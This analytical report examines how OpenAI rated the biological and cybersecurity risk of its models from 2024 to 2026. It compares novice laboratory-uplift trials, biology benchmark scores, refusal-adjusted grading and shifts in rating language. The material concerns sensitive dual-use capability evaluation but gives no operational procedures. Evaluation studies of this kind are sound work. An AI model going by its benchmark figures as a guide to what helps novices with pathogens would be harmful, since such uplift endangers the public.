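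Hong and colleagues then divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and found that more of the AI group completed 21 of them. The steps aren't independent, so this is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be. The same people attempted all the tasks, and anyone who reached a late step had already passed the earlier ones, so a modest lead at the start of a task could carry through to the end.

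To get a more precise estimate, the researchers combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of any benefit. This is probably the best single estimate of uplift from the models of mid-2025, but it describes one typical task, and making a virus requires success at several tasks in a row.

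### OpenAI's laboratory studies and the Los Alamos pilot

OpenAI has also run or supported laboratory studies, which would be the most relevant evidence for its biology rating, but it does not seem to have published their results. The Astra card lists "previous wet-lab uplift studies" among OpenAI's sources of evidence on biology without describing them. By June 2025, OpenAI had also worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory on AI's role in laboratories.

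The closest public evidence is a pilot from Los Alamos that may have grown out of that work. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited 10 Los Alamos employees who had never worked with biological samples. Five could use the internet, and the other five could use both the internet and OpenAI's o1. Each person had about three days to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin.

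Three of the five people with o1 succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If four successes were spread at random among the 10 people, the o1 group would get at least three of them about 26% of the time, so the result is only a hint that o1 helped. After a second attempt, four people with o1 had succeeded. The total for the group without o1 is unclear, because Romero-Severson and colleagues report one success on the first attempt and one more on the second but give the total as three. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, which makes the two groups harder to compare.

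The observations from these trials are more useful than the numbers because they include problems that a multiple-choice test score wouldn't show. In early runs, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it often told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Switching to o1 seemed to fix this, but people complained that its long answers slowed them down.

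Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that studies like theirs should aim to describe how AI helps or hinders people, since such studies will usually be too small for statistical tests. That is good advice for designing safeguards, but it is less helpful for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, which requires some estimate of how large the effect is.

### Large gains on computer tasks

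Novices benefit much more when the whole task takes place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues at Scale AI, an AI data company, worked with SecureBio to test 57 people. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and programming experience, and each typically did one longer task, with or without AI. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later, Claude Opus 4.

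Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to more than 17% with it, which is about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but these figures are odds ratios, not ratios of accuracy. The effect is still large, and the interval excludes a small one.

On SecureBio's virology test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts with the internet scored 22.2%. Novices using AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. However, only ten people took the written tests, and the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had much more time on some tasks.

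The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. On a molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49.2%, while novices using them scored 25.3%. Novices evidently fail to use some of a model's ability even before they enter a laboratory, because they ask poor questions or reject good answers. They were also overconfident. Novices with AI were right about 45% of the time when they said they were 100% sure of an answer, and a confident mistake in a laboratory can waste days.

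On one long virology task, people with AI did no better than those without it (53.4% and 58.2%). Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave everyone the key scientific paper, so people with AI no longer had an advantage in finding it. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions. If their explanation is right, much of AI's benefit on such tasks comes from finding the right source, as SecureBio's testers had noticed with ChatGPT agent.

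### Bad advice or unskilled hands

The simplest explanation for the difference between the computer and laboratory results is that AI can't teach manual skill. OpenAI relied on this idea in 2024 to argue that its models did not enable non-experts. The Active Site trial gives it some support, since both groups rated YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work, as more helpful than any AI model. But more than half of the internet group grew cells, which experts had expected to be hard because it requires practiced manual and visual skills.

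Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), researchers from SecureBio and RAND, later found another cause by reading the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the DNA task, in which participants had to choose materials and a method on a computer before starting the laboratory work.

According to the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials but only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most of them failed at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of them had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded, compared with 21% of the original 56.

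Wrong advice was part of the problem, as Hong and colleagues had also noticed. If everyone in the AI group who requested materials had used the right materials and method, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who recognized good advice may also have been better at the laboratory work.

Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. This weakens the case for applying the 2025 result to Astra or GPT-6.2. The newer models give better advice, but only another trial could show how much more novices achieve with it.

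### What the null result leaves open

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Experts and skilled forecasters gave lower estimates, 12% and 27%, but these were also far too high. With so few successes, the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect. Hong and colleagues estimate that it would have had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise it to about 17%.

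Based on scores on biology tests, well-informed forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but in the trial the rate did not rise. Anyone who relied on the same scores to judge a model in 2025 should therefore have become less confident that it met OpenAI's High threshold.

Other features of the trial could bias its results in either direction. Active Site provided a working laboratory stocked with everything participants needed. It also separated the process into tasks, so nobody had to obtain materials or complete a whole project. Real attackers would face these obstacles, and AI might or might not help with them. On the other hand, an attacker could work for longer than eight weeks and study at home, which the participants were not allowed to do.

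Participants also varied in how much they used the models, even though everyone had four hours of training in using AI. Some barely used them, and 40% never uploaded a photograph of their work. Those who used AI more did not clearly do better in the cell task. Hong and colleagues see this as evidence against a simple link between use and success, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a strong link (an odds ratio of 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73). People who were struggling may have asked the models for more help, which would hide a benefit.

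Confidence in AI fell among participants who had access to it, because they saw the models make mistakes, and rose among those without access. A company therefore shouldn't rely on people's impressions of how useful AI would be to a novice. OpenAI's expert testers gave such opinions about ChatGPT agent without watching novices use it.

### Epoch AI's critique and the cost of waiting

Before any of these trials appeared, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the biology tests of eight AI developers in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025). It concluded that a low score is good evidence of low risk, but a high score is ambiguous because question sets almost always leave out real-world complications. By mid-2025, models were doing so well on most public biology tests that the scores could no longer provide reassurance.

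They also objected to ProtocolQA specifically, because a real attacker could look up the correct version of a published procedure. This makes even a low score less reassuring, since a model that can't find the error might still help someone who is following the right procedure. ProtocolQA was the only one of the four recurring tests on which Astra scored below OpenAI's mark.

Ho and Berg found the companies' private tests hard to interpret. Anthropic, for example, reported that people planning with only the internet scored 25% on average, and treated a fivefold improvement as a sign of significant additional risk. Taken literally, that would require a score of 125%. Ho and Berg also noted that the biology section of the o3 card was much shorter than those in OpenAI's earlier cards.

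Despite these criticisms, they thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. The tests made it plausible, but did not show, that AI lets amateurs make weapons, and better evidence would be slow and expensive to get. They suggested laboratory trials about every six months, and warned that a trial could still overstate or understate the risk.

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* makes a stronger case against waiting. SecureBio ranks question sets above theoretical arguments and below laboratory trials, and accepts that a good trial is the most convincing evidence short of an actual attack. But if researchers choose the wrong participants or tasks, people may read the result as "no risk" when the trial could not have detected the risk.

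SecureBio develops such question sets, so it has an interest in defending them, but its argument about timing is sound. Active Site's trial took a team of four more than a year to set up and run, and cost $1.9 million, according to a post by one of its senior authors for METR (2026). Four new leading models came out during the trial. By the time the results appeared, OpenAI was selling newer models than those participants had used.

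A commenter on SecureBio's essay pointed out that a positive trial result stays informative for longer than a negative one. If one model clearly helps novices, a more capable successor presumably does too, whereas a negative result doesn't rule out that the next model will help. Waiting for trials therefore works better for confirming that a threshold has been crossed than for showing that the latest model is below it.

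The METR post recommends combining the two methods. Companies would run question sets on every model, and independent researchers would use a laboratory trial about twice a year to check what the scores mean. Companies would build safeguards before a trial showed they were needed, since good filters take months to develop. The post adds the condition that a company must be able to tighten its safeguards after release, which excludes open-weight models such as gpt-oss.

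### What each standard of proof would conclude

The Active Site estimate makes it possible to see how much a rating depends on the meaning of "meaningful" help, which OpenAI has never defined with a number. Let R be how many times as likely a novice is to succeed at a typical task with AI. The published interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, roughly fits a bell curve for the logarithm of R with a mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.32. The probability that R is greater than some value m is then

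P(R > m) = 1 − Φ((ln m − 0.33) / 0.32),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table uses the same illustrative cutoffs as before: a rule-in standard makes a model High only if this probability is at least 90%, and a rule-out standard makes it High unless the probability is below 5%.

| "Meaningful" help means that AI makes success | Probability for mid-2025 models | Rule-in standard | Rule-out standard |
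|---|---|---|---|
| More likely by any amount | 85% | Not High | High |
| At least 1.5 times as likely | About 40% | Not High | High |
| At least twice as likely | About 13% | Not High | High |
| At least three times as likely | About 1% | Not High | Not High |

The mid-2025 models would have been rated below High under a rule-in standard on any of these definitions, and High under a rule-out standard unless "meaningful" meant something close to a tripling. Given the trial's results, OpenAI's precaution with ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 is therefore defensible, even though the most likely effect was modest. Its April 2025 rating of o3 as below High is also defensible, but only under a rule-in standard or a demanding definition of meaningful help.

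These probabilities concern harmless tasks in a well-equipped laboratory and can't be applied to the models of late 2026. Under a rule-out standard, GPT-6.2 Astra would be rated High, because the models' advice has improved and no published trial shows that novices still gain little from it. Under a rule-in standard, it would remain below High in biology. Zhang and colleagues found large gains, but only on computer tasks. The public trials support treating the model as High as a precaution, but not OpenAI's statement that it "meets" the threshold. That statement would need stronger results from laboratory studies, which OpenAI may have but has not published.

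## Ratings and test scores compared, 2024 to 2026

Laboratory trials with novices are too slow and expensive to run for every model, so the nearest thing to a continuous record is OpenAI's scores on the four recurring biology tests. Comparing these scores with the ratings can show whether OpenAI's wording changed when its results did, though not whether a model reached the High threshold.

### OpenAI's ratings beside its biology scores

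In the table, scores in parentheses are refusal-adjusted. Ranges come from OpenAI's written comparisons with expert scores. A dash means OpenAI had not yet introduced the test. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the table has only Mowshowitz's overall description of the tests for High.

| Model | OpenAI's wording on biology | Virology | ProtocolQA | Tacit knowledge | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
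| Expert mark used in 2026 | | 31% | 54% | 80% | 36.4% |
| o1 (Dec. 2024) | Medium; "do not enable non-experts" | 59%, easier version | Similar to o3-mini's 23% | 63–80% | — |
| Deep research (Feb. 2025) | Medium; "on the cusp" | 55%, easier version | 28% | 72% | — |
| o3 (April 2025) | Below High; "on the cusp" | Above 40%, easier version | Below 42% | 63–80% | Below 36.4% in a later run |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | "treat this launch as High" | Above 40%, easier version | Below 42% | 63–80% | — |
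| GPT-5 (Aug. 2025) | Treated as High; "remains on the cusp" | Above 22.1% | Below 42% | 63–80% | One point above o3 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | "continuing to treat" it as High | Above 22.1% | Below 54% | 65% (83.8%) | Slightly above earlier models |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | "precautionarily treated as High" | 55.5% | 43.5% | At most 84.1% after adjustment | 48.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra (Sept. 2026) | "reaches" High in the summary; "precautionarily treated as High" in the detailed section | 55.78% (63.11%) | 41.36% (45.37%) | 63.33% (90.00%) | 48.44% (63.46%) |
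| GPT-6.2 Astra (Nov. 2026) | "meet" the High threshold | Slightly lower overall | | | |

The scores and the wording mostly changed at different times. The largest jump on ProtocolQA was from 28% for deep research in February 2025 to 43% for one version of o3 in April, but OpenAI used the same "on the cusp" sentence for both models. ChatGPT agent scored below the median expert's 42% in July 2025, and Astra's unadjusted score 14 months later was also below it. Over the same period, OpenAI's summary wording changed from "treat this launch as High" to "reaches".

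The jump to 43% may be smaller than it looks, because OpenAI later lowered that score to below the median expert's. The test has 108 questions, so the one-point gap between 43% and the median expert's score was about one question.

### What changed in the tests

The virology test changed the most. OpenAI switched to the harder version in August 2025, so Astra's 55.78% is a better result than o1's 59%.

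Between March and July 2026, OpenAI also raised the expert score it compares models with on this test from 22.1% to 31%, its estimate for the 80th percentile of experts. Even o1 and o3, which scored 35% and 44% on the harder version, would have exceeded 31%. The question set may also have changed, since OpenAI reported 350 questions in July but 322 in September, the number SecureBio gives.

OpenAI now compares models with the 80th percentile of experts on the other three tests, but on the tacit knowledge test it uses the experts' consensus score of 80%. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* gives the 80th percentile on this test as only 63%. If OpenAI had used 63% as the mark, every model in the table from o1 to GPT-5.4 would have passed, and Astra would have passed by a fraction of a question without any adjustment. OpenAI would then have rated o3 below High even though it passed two of the four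 tests.

Scores also depend on which version of a model OpenAI tests. The helpful-only version sometimes scores lower than the version with safety training, even though it should reveal more of the model's ability. On SecureBio's human pathogens test, OpenAI reported 53.7% for GPT-5 with safety training and 42.9% for the helpful-only version. For o3, the scores were 58.3% and 46.0%. Refusals were rare in both versions, so they don't explain the gap. OpenAI also ran its GPT-5 tests with the model set to write longer answers than customers could request.

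Between July and September 2026, OpenAI changed how it graded some cybersecurity tests. It replaced the grader for SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in JavaScript engines, and adopted a scoring method for ExploitBench that it said slightly raised the results.

Chance matters too, because the tests are short. If the questions are a random sample of the skill, the 95% margin of error on a score is about

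1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the score and n is the number of questions. For Astra, the margin is about 5 points on virology, 9 on ProtocolQA, 12 on tacit knowledge and 8 on TroubleshootingBench. (The margin for a comparison between two models is usually smaller, since both answer the same questions.)

Astra scores below the mark on only one of the four tests, ProtocolQA. Its refusal-adjusted score is 45.37%, and adding the margin of error brings it to almost 55%, just above the mark of 54%. By Righetti's standard, which requires a clear failure, this result is too uncertain to rule much out.

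OpenAI has also begun to doubt two of the tests that Astra passed, tacit knowledge and TroubleshootingBench. GPT-5.6 scored lower than GPT-5.5 on both, and OpenAI suggested that the tests were saturated and the differences were noise. A score of 48% is far from the maximum, so "saturated" here seems to mean that the scores no longer reflect the models' ability.

If OpenAI retires both, Astra will be above the mark on one test of two, instead of three of four.

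### How refusals put Astra above the mark

Astra's score on the tacit knowledge test depends heavily on how refusals are counted. Astra scored 63.33%, or 38 of the 60 questions, which is ten short of the 80% mark (48 questions). OpenAI reported a refusal-adjusted score of 90%, or 54 questions, which is six above the mark. Astra must therefore have refused or only partly answered 16 questions and got six wrong.

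If c is the number of correct answers, w the number of wrong ones and r the number of refusals, then

unadjusted score = c / (c + w + r)

refusal-adjusted score = (c + r) / (c + w + r).

The first formula assumes that the model knew none of the answers it withheld, and the second assumes that it knew all of them. To reach the mark, Astra would have to know at least ten of the 16 answers it withheld. Guessing among the four choices on those questions would give it about four more correct answers, bringing its score to 70%. If it did as well on them as on the 44 questions it answered, of which it got 38 right, it would score 86%.

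Astra probably has the knowledge to pass, because safety-trained models tend to refuse dangerous questions, which aren't necessarily the ones that are hard for them. But the published scores aren't enough to be sure. On the other three tests, the adjustment doesn't change whether Astra passes.

GPT-5.2 Thinking, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 also passed only because of the adjustment. Unadjusted scores on this test have fallen, from 72% for deep research to 65% for GPT-5.4 and 63.33% for Astra. More refusals lower the unadjusted score. They raise the adjusted score if the model would have got some of those questions wrong, and a model that refused every question would have an adjusted score of 100%.

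The refusal-adjusted score suits a rule-out standard because OpenAI counts every refusal as correct. If a model still scores below the mark, refusals don't explain the low score. But a high adjusted score is weak evidence for a rule-in finding such as "meets", because part of it may come from safety training that makes the model refuse more often.

The same caution applies to the apparent progress from GPT-5.6 to Astra. Before adjustment, Astra scored 0.3 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on virology, 2.1 points lower on ProtocolQA and 0.4 points higher on TroubleshootingBench. This supports OpenAI's view that the large jumps in some of Astra's reported scores came mostly from refusals.

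### SecureBio's results for the 2026 models

SecureBio tests models with its own questions, so its results are a partial check on OpenAI's. Like OpenAI, it tests models before release, and both use the same virology test. SecureBio leaves out questions that a model refuses, whereas OpenAI counts them as correct. SecureBio scored Astra at 57.8% on the virology test, and OpenAI's figures give about 60% when recalculated without the refused questions.

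| SecureBio test | Experts | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.6 Sol, best version | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 22.6% | 42.0% | 41.4% | 53.5% | 57.8% | Somewhat better |
| Human pathogens | 30.8% | 58.3% | 53.7% | 68.4% | 65.9% | Somewhat better |
| Molecular biology | 32.4% | 49.2% | 48.0% | 60.0% | | Worse |
| World-Class Biology | | 44.1% | 47.6% | 68.3% | 61.6% | Worse |

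Scores improved most clearly between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.6 in July 2026, rising by 12 to 21 points on all four tests. Some of the increase may come from reporting the best of several versions of GPT-5.6, but that is unlikely to explain all of it. On World-Class Biology, the hardest test, GPT-5.5 had already reached 59.7%.

OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology and kept that rating through GPT-5.6, eleven months later. The introductions to its cards became firmer only with Astra, whose results were mixed compared with GPT-5.6's.

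Scores on SecureBio's tests are also hard to compare. In July, OpenAI reported that a helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol, when asked to rebuild published AI tools for biology, reached 85% of the original tools' performance. In September, OpenAI reported 69% for Sol and 83% for Astra on the six tasks it used to compare the two models. The September comparison is fairer because both models did the same tasks, and it shows a large gain. But readers who saw only the headline scores, 85% for Sol and 83% for Astra, would conclude that progress had stopped.

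SecureBio judged overall that GPT-5.6 could give "substantial uplift to some actors", for example laboratory experts with little computational experience. It also found important limitations in the model's judgment, communication and handling of risk. The uplift finding is evidence of real help, but the High threshold is about novices, who would have more trouble noticing the model's poor judgment.

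### o3 and ChatGPT agent: similar scores, different ratings

ChatGPT agent scored in the same ranges as o3 on the three recurring tests that OpenAI ran on it. With browsing, both models also scored above 20% in all five stages of the long-form questions about weapons. OpenAI rated o3 below High in April but treated the agent as High in July.

In the cybersecurity section of the July card, OpenAI wrote that the agent performed comparably to o3 and was "likewise below our High capability threshold". It treated that similarity as a reason to leave the cybersecurity rating unchanged, but it raised the biology rating even though the test scores were similar there too.

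Both decisions make sense if OpenAI thought o3 was far below the threshold in cybersecurity and very close to it in biology. If so, its existing view of o3 contributed at least as much to the July rating as the agent's scores did. SecureBio's findings about search were new evidence, but they were based on ten questions and the opinions of expert testers.

### GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: a large rise, the same rating

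In August 2025, OpenAI tested GPT-5's main reasoning model on five simulated network attacks. The model completed none without hints in 30 attempts at each. Three months later, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed six of eight simulated attacks, and its capture-the-flag score was nearly triple GPT-5's. OpenAI rated both models below High in cybersecurity.

A rating depends on the level a model reaches, so a large rise in test scores doesn't by itself justify a higher rating. But OpenAI used different rules to combine test results in cybersecurity and biology. In cybersecurity, a model had to pass all three tests before OpenAI would treat it as High, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not pass all three. In biology, OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 as High because it passed three of four tests.

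Astra's ProtocolQA score would have kept it below High in biology if OpenAI had applied its cybersecurity rule there. In cybersecurity, OpenAI would probably have treated GPT-5.2-Codex as High in December 2025 if it had accepted a pass on all but one of the tests, because the model missed only the CVE-Bench threshold, judging by OpenAI's published reasons. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity two months later.

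One argument for the difference is that OpenAI found every severe cyberattack it studied had required all three skills, so a model without one of them might not be able to carry out such an attack. The four biology tests overlap much more, since they all concern laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, so missing the mark on one is weaker evidence of what a model can't do. However, OpenAI did not give this as its reason, and an attacker who has the missing skill could supply it.

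### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2: firmer wording without better scores

Between September and November 2026, OpenAI's wording on biology went from "precautionarily treated as High" to "meet", although the test results had barely changed.

The September phrase, though, comes from the card's detailed biology section, while the November phrase comes from the summary of ratings. In the September summary, OpenAI had already written that Astra "reaches" High, which means the same as "meets". The summaries' wording therefore became firmer between July and September and remained equally firm in November.

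GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are therefore the better pair for judging the change. In July, OpenAI wrote in Sol's detailed biology section that three of four tests were above the marks, that two of those three might be saturated, that the models should "thus be precautionarily treated as High", and that laboratory studies might change this conclusion. In September, it repeated all four points almost unchanged in Astra's section, and only the summary differed.

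OpenAI's wording was already inconsistent in July, when OpenAI described the same decision in one document with phrases ranging from a precaution to a finding. In the introduction, OpenAI wrote that it was "treating" the GPT-5.6 models as High in both biology and cybersecurity. At the start of the section on ratings, it wrote that it had "determined" that they "warrant" the High designation. In the cybersecurity section, it wrote that the two smaller models "do reach our High threshold" and described one of its tests as important evidence that Sol "has High cybersecurity capability".

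### Four explanations for the changes

Four things could explain the changes in OpenAI's ratings. The models may have become more capable. OpenAI may have reversed its standard of proof. A High rating may have become easier to give once safeguards were ready. Or the tests may no longer rule anything out. The table compares each explanation with the main changes in wording.

| Change | Did capability rise? | Did the standard of proof change? | Were new safeguards ready? | Had the tests stopped ruling the level out? |
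|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, April to July 2025: below High to treated as High | A little | Yes | Yes | No more than in April |
| Cybersecurity, Dec. 2025 to Feb. 2026: not High to treated as High | A little | Yes | Yes | Yes, the last threshold was passed |
| Cybersecurity, July to Sept. 2026: High to Critical | A lot | No, OpenAI made a positive finding | Yes | Yes, but direct attacks were stronger evidence |
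| Biology, July to Nov. 2026: treated as High to "meets" | Mixed results | Not openly | No new duties | No more than in July |

Rising capability explains the direction of the rating changes better than their timing. Models in late 2026 are clearly better at biology questions than o1 was, and they have improved even more in cybersecurity. But in both fields, OpenAI first treated a model as High after a small improvement, then kept that rating through much larger ones. The Critical rating is an exception, because it followed a specific new capability. In July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol could not turn its discoveries into a complete attack on real software. Astra did so in September, and OpenAI raised the rating to Critical.

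**A reversed standard of proof** fits the first High rating in each field, since OpenAI gave both ratings while admitting that it lacked definitive evidence. The GPT-5.4 card also supports this explanation, because its wording follows a rule-out standard in cybersecurity and self-improvement. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out. It did rule out High in self-improvement, writing that GPT-5.4 did not have "a plausible chance" of reaching the threshold. Models had clearly failed one of the main self-improvement tests, with none solving more than 8.33% of it.

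OpenAI did not apply the new rule-out standard everywhere. It rated gpt-oss below High by comparing it with o3, a model it had never ruled out as High. In September 2026 it wrote that Astra "does not reach" High in self-improvement, although Astra had solved 32 of 41 research bugs. That score is hard to call a clear failure, and 11 weeks later OpenAI found that the next version met the threshold. Under the rule-out standard, Astra would probably have been rated precautionary High in September.

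**The availability of safeguards** fits the timing best. OpenAI announced its biology safeguards in June 2025 and treated a model as High in July. It first used its cybersecurity safeguards in February 2026 and in March described them as the product of an "intensive, months-long" effort, so it was probably already working on them when it rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex below High. The one model OpenAI declined to treat as High in the summer of 2025, gpt-oss, was also the one it could not protect after release.

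This timing doesn't prove that OpenAI waited for the safeguards before raising its ratings. It built the safeguards because it expected its models to reach High, so the same forecast may explain both. Two cases also suggest that the ratings don't simply follow the safeguards. In August 2026, before it had finished the protections needed for release, OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical and paused work that did not meet its new controls. In April 2025, it had a working biology monitor on a model that it rated below High.

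Safeguards also reduce the downside of a mistaken High rating, which is a legitimate reason to require less evidence for one. A company that reasoned this way would act much as OpenAI did, but it would explain that its rating depended partly on the consequences of a mistake. OpenAI presented its ratings as judgments about capability and uncertainty.

The loss of informative tests came too late to explain the first High rating in biology. OpenAI's o3 scored above the company's current marks on one of four tests and ChatGPT agent on one of three, but OpenAI rated o3 below High and treated ChatGPT agent as High. The number rose to three of four with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, partly because of the adjustment for refusals. By then OpenAI had been treating its leading models as High for four months.

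The passed marks are a good reason to keep the precaution, and OpenAI first gave that reason in the GPT-5.6 card, after months of citing earlier models. In cybersecurity, the tests stopped being informative at the time of the change in February 2026, when GPT-5.3-Codex passed the last of the three thresholds. Later tests also quickly became less informative. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used 63 capture-the-flag challenges chosen because GPT-5.3-Codex seldom solved them, and Sol scored 96.7%. By September, OpenAI had retired both the capture-the-flag test and CVE-Bench.

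However, a test that can no longer show that a model is below a threshold doesn't necessarily show that the model is above it. Such a test can justify the wording "cannot rule out" or "treated as High", but not "meets".

None of the four explanations accounts for OpenAI's firmer wording about biology in late 2026. The scores had hardly changed, a precautionary rating already required the same safeguards, and OpenAI did not announce a new standard.

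Careless editing remains the simplest explanation, since OpenAI stated the biology and cybersecurity ratings together in both the September and November summaries.
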